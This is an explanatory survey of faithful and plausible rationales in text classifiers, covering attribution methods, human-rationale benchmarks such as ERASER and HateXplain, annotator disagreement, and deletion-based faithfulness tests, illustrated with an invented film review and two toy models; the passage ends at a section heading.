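# Faithful and plausible rationales in text models, and their effect on human trust

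## What makes a rationale faithful or plausible

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers today are large neural networks, and nobody can follow their arithmetic from the words to the label by eye. Researchers therefore often show the label with a rationale, which is a part of the input text offered as the reason for the prediction. They usually highlight the rationale in the text.

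A rationale is faithful if it reflects what the model used to make its prediction, and plausible if a person finds it convincing as a reason for that prediction. A rationale can have either property without the other. The main worry is how a plausible but unfaithful rationale affects people's trust.

### A worked example

The difference is easiest to see in a classifier small enough to work through by hand. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses a simple one as an illustration. The program counts how often each word appears in a sentence, multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, and adds the products into a score $s$. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, then turns the score into a probability that the label is "positive".

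In an invented example, two models classify the review "Hanks gives a truly superb performance in a thin plot". The "name model" has learned to depend on the actor's name, and the "praise model" on words of praise.

| Word | Weight in the name model | Weight in the praise model |
|---|---|---|
| Hanks | +2.4 | 0 |
| superb | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| performance | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| thin | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| all other words | 0 | 0 |
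| **Score** | **+2.3** | **+2.3** |
| **Probability of "positive"** | **0.91** | **0.91** |

Both models predict positive with the same confidence. Removing "Hanks" from the sentence lowers the name model's score to −0.1, which changes its prediction to negative, but leaves the praise model's score unchanged.

Suppose the screen highlights either "superb performance" (A) or "Hanks gives" (B). Most people would call A a good reason for the label and B a strange one, but B is much closer to what the name model used to produce the label.

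The name model is exaggerated, but real classifiers can also rely on names. When Wang and Culotta fitted a classifier of this simple kind to sentences from film reviews, "spielberg" received a large positive weight, alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", and "seagal" (after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal) counted more heavily than "failure". Those names were already in the reviews, but Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted names to measure the effect in a neural network. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews after tying one actor's name to positive reviews and another's to negative ones, in only 0.3% of the training set. The model labelled 69.91% of negative test reviews correctly with the original names in place, but only 33.43% when the researchers swapped in the actor from the positive reviews. A network can therefore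 learn this sort of shortcut from very few examples, although the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data produce one as strong.

### Where highlights come from

Most highlights come from an attribution method, a procedure that gives each input word a score for its influence on the prediction. Someone then picks a cut-off and colours the words above it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods into families by how they get the score:

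- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how far the model's output moves.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word inside the network.
- LIME and similar methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around the input in question, and read the scores off the simple model.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, estimate what a word adds when it joins different subsets of the other words.

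When a model simply adds up word weights, as the name model does, deleting a word changes the score by exactly that word's weight, so it is easy to highlight the right words. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways. Eshuijs and colleagues note that different attribution methods often give diverging explanations of the same input to these networks, which suggests that some of the explanations are substantially wrong.

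Attention weights are another source of rationales. These numbers set how much a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, draws on each word as it processes another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list several studies that cast doubt on some researchers' use of these weights as ready-made highlights. They advise treating any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as one that still needs checking.

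A select-then-predict model produces its highlight on the way to the label. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. The highlight therefore shows exactly what the predictor saw, but it may not be faithful to the whole system, because the selector saw the full text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is "disappointed" that the film was so short. The selector could settle on "negative" because the word "Iran" happens to go with negative reviews in its training data, and then pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to answer "negative" too. The highlight would then show the word the predictor used but hide the influence of "Iran" on the system's decision.

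Finally, human annotators can highlight the words they regard as the reason for a label, and researchers collect these human rationales into benchmarks. No model is involved, so a human rationale describes what a model did only by coincidence or because researchers trained the model to match it.

### Faithful by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. Highlight B is an imperfect account even of the name model because it leaves out "superb" and "thin", which both entered the sum, and includes "gives", which has a weight of zero. Still, it contains the one word that decided the outcome. Highlight A captures 0.5 points of a sum in which the name supplied 2.4.

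They argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation that a person can understand has to be simpler than the model, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs, which anyone who looks can find. If a single counterexample were enough to make a method unfaithful, every method would be unfaithful and the word would be useless. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering. They left the exact measure for others to work out. The graded view has lasted, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns systems that put a network's internal states into words, explicitly adopts it.

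They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This seems right for neural networks. The name model is an exception only because its weights are printed above.

### Plausible to whom

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, add that it does not depend on whether the model was correct or whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing a highlight with human rationales or by asking people what they think of the highlight.

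Whether a rationale is plausible depends on who reads it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms in which a doctor would spot the flaw at once. People with the same expertise also differ, particularly on subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech. Even highlight B could seem plausible to someone who thinks that Tom Hanks hardly ever makes a bad film and so regards his name as decent evidence. The table below assumes a reader who expects a review's verdict to rest on its words of praise and blame.

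| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "superb performance", shown for the praise model | "Hanks gives", shown for the name model |
| **Unfaithful** | "superb performance", shown for the name model | "Hanks gives", shown for the praise model |

Within a column, the reader sees the same sentence, label, confidence of 0.91 and coloured words, and only the model differs. Plausibility depends on the highlight and the reader, while faithfulness depends on the highlight and the model, which the reader cannot see.

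Whether a highlight is faithful or plausible doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. Both models are right if the invented review's rating is four stars out of five and wrong if it is two, but each highlight stays in the same cell either way. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that an explanation can faithfully reflect how a model reached a wrong prediction. A faithful highlight is often most useful then, because seeing "Hanks gives" next to a wrong label shows a developer what to fix. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to avoid using the correct labels, since those bring in people's views about what the model ought to have done.

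### Trust and reliance

"Trust" has several meanings in this literature, and a person can trust a model in one sense but not another. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give the most careful definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, a person trusts a model if she believes it can keep to a particular "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract is the behaviour she is counting on, such as correct labels or no discrimination by race. If she has nothing to lose, there is no trust to measure, so they dismiss experiments that just ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. They found only two or three datasets in ERASER, a benchmark built on human rationales, that involved enough work and had enough at stake for the question to be meaningful.

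Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the model better or worse at keeping the contract and seeing whether the person's trust changes accordingly. In their example, people trust a system because its interface looks professional. That trust will persist however much the model degrades, so it is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent. Distrust can also be warranted, and it is the desirable outcome when a model can't do what people want from it.

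Most experiments measure something simpler, either self-reported trust or reliance. Self-reported trust is what people say about their trust in a system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's predictions, and researchers measure it by how often people do so. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong.

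Overreliance and unwarranted trust are easy to confuse. Someone who has checked that a classifier is right nine times in ten, and then always follows it, will also follow it when it is wrong. This is overreliance, even though her trust may be well founded. Someone who trusts a model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, but is not overrelying on the model while it happens to be right.

Highlights can also help people decide when to rely on a model without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the model's answer when the highlights look sensible and doubt it when they don't, and they would make better decisions. The system would therefore score well in an experiment that measures only people's decisions, even though every highlight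 would be false as a description of what the model did.

### From a plausible highlight to trust

Researchers have worried that plausible explanations might mislead since about the start of the current wave of research. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) discussed explanations produced after the fact for models that nobody can inspect directly. He warned that if developers tune these explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands, they may end up, intentionally or not, with an algorithm that presents "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this to college admissions and hiring, where people have often cited "leadership" or "originality", which are good reasons to admit someone, to justify decisions that were really based on racial or gender discrimination.

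Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, described how a field could drift toward persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. She separates descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. She writes that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. So if researchers score explanations by how people respond to them, past a certain point they reward similarity to the user's own view, even where that view is mistaken. Researchers then publish and copy the high-scoring methods, which compounds the bias. Her suggested remedy was to build the most faithful explanation first and adapt it to the reader in a separate step, so that the loss of faithfulness stays visible. Two years later, *Quantifying Interpretability and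 Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) still found an apparent consensus in the conceptual literature on the criterion that worried her, that good explanations overlap with human intuitions.

Both warnings come from position papers, which argue for the danger and do not measure it. The reasoning that they fear on the reader's part goes roughly like this:

1. The highlighted words match the reasons that I would give.
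2. So the model reasons as I do.
3. So the model will be right on the next case.

This way of thinking can be legitimate. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe a version they call intrinsic trust, which requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match her prior idea of good reasoning. A plausible highlight addresses only the second condition, so the highlight must also be faithful for her to understand how the model reasons.

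With an unfaithful highlight, therefore, the inference from 1 to 2 fails. A reader who sees "superb performance" highlighted next to the name model's prediction is wrong to infer that the model relied on those words, even though they are good reasons for the prediction. Suppose that the next review is "Hanks sleepwalks through a dull thriller", and that "dull" has a weight of −1.0 in both models and the other new words have none. The praise model gives this review a 0.27 probability of being positive, while the name model gives it 0.80. Nothing in highlight A would have led the reader to expect the name model's error, and she may well have found the highlight reassuring.

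The conclusion at 3 can still be true. Wang and Culotta point out that accidental correlations often don't reduce accuracy as long as new texts resemble the training data. For example, if Steven Spielberg keeps making films that critics like, his name remains a decent predictor, but it hurts accuracy when he makes a bad one. An unfaithful highlight removes the reader's grounds for expecting the model to be right. This matters because she can't tell when the correlation will stop holding.

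The step from 2 to 3 can also fail, even when a highlight is faithful, because the highlight shows which words the model used but very little about how it used them. For example, with zero weight on the new words, the praise model scores "Nobody could call this a superb performance" at +2.9 and predicts positive with a probability of 0.95. "Superb performance" would be a faithful highlight for this wrong prediction too.

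The intervention test clarifies the role of faithfulness. If a highlighting method marks "superb performance" whichever model is running, replacing the praise model with the name model doesn't change the highlight, so a reader who relies on it trusts the system as much as before. Her trust was unwarranted even before the swap, although the praise model deserved it. A faithful method would have highlighted the name after the swap, giving her a reason to trust the system less.

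How much faithfulness matters depends on the stakes of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one would at least make the judge hesitate, but hesitation can also do harm. If the method wrongly marks "Hanks gives" as the praise model's rationale, the reader will reject the better of the two classifiers.

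## Benchmarks built from words that people marked

Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with human rationales, which they can collect once and reuse to score any number of models. The meaning of the score depends on who marked the words, what instructions they had and whose label they were explaining.

### How the datasets came about

Human rationales began as a training aid. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to train classifiers from fewer examples. They reasoned that a person who labels a text has already noticed some evidence for the label, and could highlight it with little extra work. They used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One author, who knew the correct labels, highlighted supporting phrases in 1,800 of the reviews,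 an average of 8.55 per review. Under the guidelines, annotators had to highlight enough phrases to be convincing, choosing ones that would tell someone to see or avoid the film, but were told "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything."

For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without the phrase and trained the classifier to classify the copy with less confidence than the original. Accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

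Twelve years later, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put the film reviews and six other datasets into a common format so that researchers could score models on their rationales as well as their labels. In the table, a token is a word or punctuation mark, and the share marked comes from the training texts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of marks. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

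| Dataset | What the label states | Labelled examples | Average tokens | Share marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Whether the review is positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 9,889 | 4,761 | 1.3% | none reported |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, in answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 10,661 | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
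| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question is true | 32,091 | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a common-sense question | 10,917 | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 568,939 | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

The high kappas come from several different comparisons. For the film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote. That vote includes the annotator's own marks, so these kappas will usually be higher than ones from comparing two people directly. For FEVER, members of the team marked 24 documents and compared their marks with the existing rationales, which gave a kappa of 0.85.

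Some datasets also restrict where the marks can go. In e-SNLI, when the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, annotators could highlight words only in the second. A model may well need the first sentence to recognize this relationship, but any word its rationale includes from that sentence will count against it.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab for *HateXplain*. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. When the majority found a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify that label, about 5.5 tokens per post. Normal posts have no rationales, and it is hard to see which words anyone could mark in them. The benchmark therefore has no human highlights to compare with a model's on normal posts, and "normal" is the most common label in the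 dataset.

Several newer datasets extend this work on abusive language beyond English. *Disagreeing Rationales*, a paper on how to evaluate models when annotators differ, uses HateBRXplain, in which two experts marked 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales in Hindi, Telugu and English. Outside abusive language, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses the titles and abstracts of 954 papers on invasive species, with marked evidence for 750 of them.

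*Learning to Explain* (2026) instead uses a language model to produce the rationales and has two people check a sample. Agreement between the checkers was 0.84 for short film-review excerpts, on a scale similar to kappa. But checking a ready-made rationale leaves less room for disagreement than marking an unmarked text, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

### Scoring a highlight against the marks

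Suppose that annotators marked "truly superb performance" in the invented review "Hanks gives a truly superb performance in a thin plot". Let $H$ be the set of highlighted words and $R$ the human rationale. Token precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, and token recall is the share of marked words that the highlight includes:

$$P = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|R|}$$

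F1 combines precision (P) and recall into $2 \times P \times \text{recall} / (P + \text{recall})$, which is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, $|H \cap R| / |H \cup R|$.

Highlight A, "superb performance", has two words and people marked both, so its precision is 1. It includes two of the three words people marked, so its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. Highlight A and the human rationale share two words and contain three distinct words in total, so the IOU is 2/3. Highlight B, "Hanks gives", shares no words with the human rationale, so it scores zero on all four measures.

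| Highlight | Precision | Recall | F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb performance" (A) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| "Hanks gives" (B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The whole sentence | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

For a single text, F1 and IOU always rank highlights in the same order. The two measures can still give different results because researchers usually turn IOU into a hit or a miss, with 0.5 as the threshold, before they average over texts. With this threshold, highlight A counts as a full match and "superb" as a complete failure. DeYoung and colleagues apply the threshold to each highlighted phrase, but some later work applies it to the whole rationale, so "IOU F1" can refer to different measures in different papers.

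Researchers commonly turn an attribution method's scores into a highlight by selecting the highest-scoring words, as many as people marked on average. If that number is three, a perfectly accurate account of the name model would highlight its three largest positive contributions, "Hanks", "superb" and "performance". People marked two of these words, so the F1 is 0.67, not far below that of highlight A. The comparison treats all highlighted words alike, so it misses the most important fact about this model, which is that "Hanks" supplied 2.4 of the 2.9 positive points.

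DeYoung and colleagues also avoid a fixed cut-off by ranking the words by score, calculating precision and recall at every possible cut-off, and taking the area under the resulting curve. The values are hard to interpret without a baseline. On the common-sense questions of CoS-E, attention weights reached 0.606, compared with 0.594 for random scores. On Evidence Inference, where annotators marked very little of each article, attention weights reached 0.506, compared with only 0.014 for random scores.

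### Marking enough and marking everything

A person who stops after marking enough evidence for a label leaves other good evidence unmarked. If a model used that evidence, a highlight that faithfully shows it will score lower on precision. DeYoung and colleagues recognised that many existing rationales were incomplete, so they paid for new ones in three of the datasets and asked for all the evidence. Rationales covered 7.45% of the text in 150 film reviews with the original marks and 19.10% in 50 reviews with exhaustive marks. The number of marked phrases per review rose from about 8 to about 12, and the average phrase was nearly twice as long. In Evidence Inference, the share of text covered rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. The reviews and annotators also changed, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

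Other researchers have asked people to mark as little text as possible. In *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset about moral language, each marked phrase had to be the smallest piece of text that conveys a moral sentiment. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) similarly defines a rationale as the smallest set of words sufficient to convey the moral meaning behind the label.

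Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how instructions affect which words people mark. They gave crowd workers 100 film-review excerpts and 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct label, and varied how they asked for the important words. In the film excerpts, workers marked 21% of the words when told to mark every word whose removal would make them less confident in the label, and 45% when shown examples with long, continuous phrases marked. The removal instruction also produced the highest agreement between workers on the film excerpts, while showing examples did not improve agreement. These agreement results mostly did not hold for the common-sense questions.

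The wording can change which attribution method looks better. Chiang and Lee compared the workers' marks with highlights for a classifier built on the language model BERT. Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient method when they used the marks from the removal instruction (a kappa of 0.47 against 0.42), but worse when they used the marks from the long-phrase examples (0.34 against 0.41). The classifier and the excerpts were the same in both comparisons. A hundred excerpts are too few to put much weight on the exact gaps, but two researchers who each had only one of these sets of marks could have drawn opposite conclusions.

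Some annotators also do the job badly. Among workers whose past clients had approved more than 80% of their work, about 17% of the responses to the common-sense questions contained no marks, although Chiang and Lee had warned in the instructions that they would reject such responses. The figure was 1.7% among workers with approval rates above 95%, but even some of these workers marked only the first word, or mostly words such as "the" and "is". Anyone who uses a benchmark would want to know how its makers dealt with such responses, but when Chiang and Lee reviewed the documentation for the seven ERASER datasets, they found no detailed instructions for three of them and little information about the annotators for the other four.

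### Disagreement between annotators

Careful annotators with the same instructions still mark different words. Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators on a sample of film reviews and found that the least thorough marked 5.02 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11.36. Of the phrases the least thorough annotator marked, 91.4% overlapped with a phrase marked by at least one other person, but that annotator found only 39.7% of the phrases marked by the most thorough one. So people seem to agree fairly well on the most obvious evidence and differ mainly in how much else they mark.

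Annotators can also agree on which words matter but disagree about what they mean, and an overlap score would count this as a success. For example, one annotator marked part of "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence that a review was positive, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence that it was negative.

For HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. This measure of agreement resembles kappa but works with any number of annotators. The two experts who marked the Brazilian comments reached 0.75 on the labels and 0.62 on the rationales. When annotators disagree, researchers who want a single reference must decide how to merge the marks. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* keeps every word that any annotator marked. *Learning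 from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses two versions of HateXplain, one with all of those words and one with only the words that every annotator marked.

The choice matters even in a ten-word review. Suppose that three people mark "superb", "truly superb performance" and "gives a truly superb performance".

| Reference | Words in the reference | F1 of highlight A | F1 of highlight B |
|---|---|---|---|
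| Marked by all three | superb | 0.67 | 0 |
| Marked by at least two | truly superb performance | 0.80 | 0 |
| Marked by anyone | gives a truly superb performance | 0.57 | 0.29 |

With the most inclusive reference, highlight A has an IOU of 0.4, which falls below the usual threshold. Highlight B gets some credit for the word "gives", which neither model used.

Merging treats the differences as noise around one right answer. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested whether the differences follow demographic lines. They recruited 744 people to work on two sentiment datasets and a set of common-sense questions, and divided them equally into six groups by age (younger or older) and by whether they identified as Black, Latino or White. One person from each group labelled each text and marked the reasons for the label. The researchers compared the marks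 only on texts where all six people had chosen the same label, between 152 and 209 per dataset, so that different labels could not explain differences in the marks.

The marks still differed between groups. White annotators' rationales were on average closer to everyone else's, and those of young Black annotators were further away, especially on the sentiment tasks. Jakobsen and colleagues also extracted rationales from 16 language models. On the sentiment tasks, these matched older annotators' marks better than younger annotators' marks within each ethnic group, except for White annotators on the film excerpts. The gaps were modest. With a gradient-based method, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the best-matched group was on average 0.054 ahead of the worst-matched.

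Each text had only one annotator from each group, so the study can't show how much two people in the same group would have differed. Some of the disagreement surely comes from individual differences. But the averages suggest that models would score somewhat differently on a benchmark marked by one narrow group than on one marked by another.

### Why a high score cannot show faithfulness

Even if everyone agreed perfectly, the score would still compare only the highlight with the human rationale. Highlight A therefore gets 0.80 and highlight B gets zero whether the praise model or the name model is running. A program that highlighted words from a list of praise could score well without running a classifier at all. DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with human rationales does not establish whether a model relied on those words, so ERASER includes separate scores that measure how the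 prediction changes when the words are deleted.

The annotators never saw the model, so at best they recorded why they would choose a label themselves. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that most datasets were instead built by giving annotators the "correct" label and asking them to justify it. In HateXplain, people justified the label that the majority had chosen, and Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original labellers to do the highlighting.

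The label may also be doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 HateXplain posts on which a model disagreed with the official label. Two researchers judged the official label problematic for 335 of them. Because they reviewed only disagreements, this is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole dataset. Still, a rationale for a wrong label is a poor standard for any model.

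A highlight that matches the words people marked may be somewhat more likely to be faithful, because an accurate model may use much the same evidence as people do. How much more likely depends on the model, and the benchmark doesn't measure that. When Zaidan and colleagues removed the marked phrases from the training reviews, the resulting classifier did much worse, so the marks had captured a lot of the useful evidence. But they also found that the unmarked parts of the reviews helped the classifier, so a model can gain accuracy from words that nobody would offer as a reason, such as an actor's name. In the study by Jakobsen and colleagues, the larger models tended to predict slightly better, but their rationales matched people's marks less well in most cases.

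A low score is also ambiguous. The attribution method may have failed, the model may have used evidence that people would reject, or it may have used good evidence that the annotators didn't mark. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* favours the film reviews for measuring agreement because the task is so simple that a model's failure to understand the text can't explain a mismatch. The other three causes remain possible, although exhaustive marking makes the last less likely.

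### What the marked words are still good for

None of this is an argument against using human rationales for training, which was their original purpose. Zaidan and colleagues found that training with them improved accuracy, and that gain doesn't depend on treating the marks as a description of any model. Mathew and colleagues also report that models trained with human rationales showed less unintended bias against communities targeted by hate speech.

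Researchers disagree more about whether to train for plausibility itself. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against it because a system built to convince people may offer unfaithful justifications. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, reply that the answer depends on what the training changes. They leave the attribution method unchanged and train the classifier to respond more strongly to the words that people marked than to random words from the same text. For a small language model trained on hate speech, agreement with the human rationales rose by 1.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.8. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points in agreement but lost 9.4 in accuracy.

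This seems like a good answer to the ethical worry, as long as the highlights track the change in the classifier. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation assumes a perfectly faithful attribution method and that none is apparent, but they take their experiments to suggest that the available methods are good enough. If the assumption fails, a rise in agreement could hide the model's reliance on other words.

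The same condition applies when a developer uses human rationales to check whether a model relies on accepted evidence. Suppose she already has good reason to think that an attribution method is faithful to her classifier, and the method highlights "Hanks gives". The score of zero then suggests that the classifier may be classifying films by their actors. If she doesn't know whether the method is faithful, the same zero could come from an unfaithful highlight of the praise model, and she might throw away the better classifier.

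## Tests of whether the marked words drove the prediction

To test whether "Hanks gives" is a faithful highlight, a developer can delete those words from the review and run the classifier again. If the model relied on them, its prediction should change. Most tests of faithfulness build on this idea. They don't require human rationales, and unlike overlap scores, their results depend on the model being tested.

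### Deleting the highlight, or deleting everything else

DeYoung and colleagues use two measures of this kind in ERASER. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model $m$ gives to the label $j$ when it reads the text $x$, where $j$ is the label it predicts for the full text. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

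$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the model's prediction falls when the rationale is deleted. A large fall suggests that the model needed those words. Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when only the rationale remains, so a small fall means that the rationale is enough for the prediction. A faithful rationale should therefore have a high comprehensiveness score and, somewhat confusingly, a low sufficiency score.

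Suppose a neural network has learned to rely on actors' names, much as the name model does, and assigns a 0.90 probability of being positive to the invented review "Hanks gives a truly superb performance in a thin plot".

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb performance" (A) | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
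| "Hanks gives" (B) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Highlight B scores much better on both tests, although it shares no words with the human rationale and highlight A overlaps with it well. For the praise model, highlight A does better on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of −0.04, compared with 0 and 0.41 for highlight B. The negative value means that the praise model is more confident when given "superb performance" alone than when given the full text, because the full text also contains the word "thin".

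A researcher testing an attribution method has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the falls in probability. They also do this with words in random order, because deleting half of a text will change many predictions whichever half it is. For a classifier of film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. LIME did best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. The tests may somewhat overstate how good LIME is, because LIME computes its scores in nearly the same way, by removing words and recording the model's output.

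The measures are not very informative when a model has learned little. No method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.05 on the clinical-trial articles of Evidence Inference, where the classifier performed poorly. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) likewise predicts that faithfulness will be hard to detect when a model does not rely on specific signals.

Both measures remain in use for much larger models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of removing attention layers from language models, applies the two measures to highlights from LIME and a Shapley method, using 200 texts per dataset to save computing time. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also uses comprehensiveness but calls it "sensitivity".

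### When the tests disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree about highlights A and B, but they can also conflict. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and either word is enough for a network to give "positive" a probability of 0.90. "Masterpiece" alone keeps the probability at 0.90, so its sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. But deleting it changes nothing, because "superb" is still there, so its comprehensiveness is also 0, as it would be for an irrelevant word. Now suppose deleting "truly" lowers the probability to 0.85, and "truly" alone gives 0.50. "Truly" is then a better highlight than "masterpiece" by comprehensiveness (0.05 against 0) but a much worse one by sufficiency (0.40 against 0).

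Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their third measure, infidelity, applies to attribution scores. If $\phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ a random change to the input $x$ and $s$ the model's output, infidelity is

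$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. For the name model, the word weights have an infidelity of zero when $s$ is the score before the logistic function, because $s$ is then the sum of the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the existing ways of measuring faithfulness as "inequivalent".

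The ERASER results show that such reversals also happen in practice, with real classifiers. On five of the seven datasets, gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness and lost to them on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps were at most 0.015, so each reversal doesn't mean much on its own. But researchers who reported only one measure would often have ranked the two methods differently depending on which measure they chose.

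Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a difference in what the tests check, not to measurement error. A highlight can mean that the prediction depends on the marked words or that those words are enough for it, and each test checks one of these claims. They argue that researchers should choose the test that fits the use. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method gives each of the pair 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons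 would.

Testing factors one at a time can miss factors that influenced the prediction. If the lender's model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test wrongly suggests that neither factor mattered. The same happens with "superb" and "masterpiece" if either word is enough for a positive prediction, because deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged.

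Reporting both comprehensiveness and sufficiency seems sensible when readers take highlights as the model's reasons. A reader who sees "superb performance" highlighted will probably assume that the model used these words and that they mostly explain the label.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

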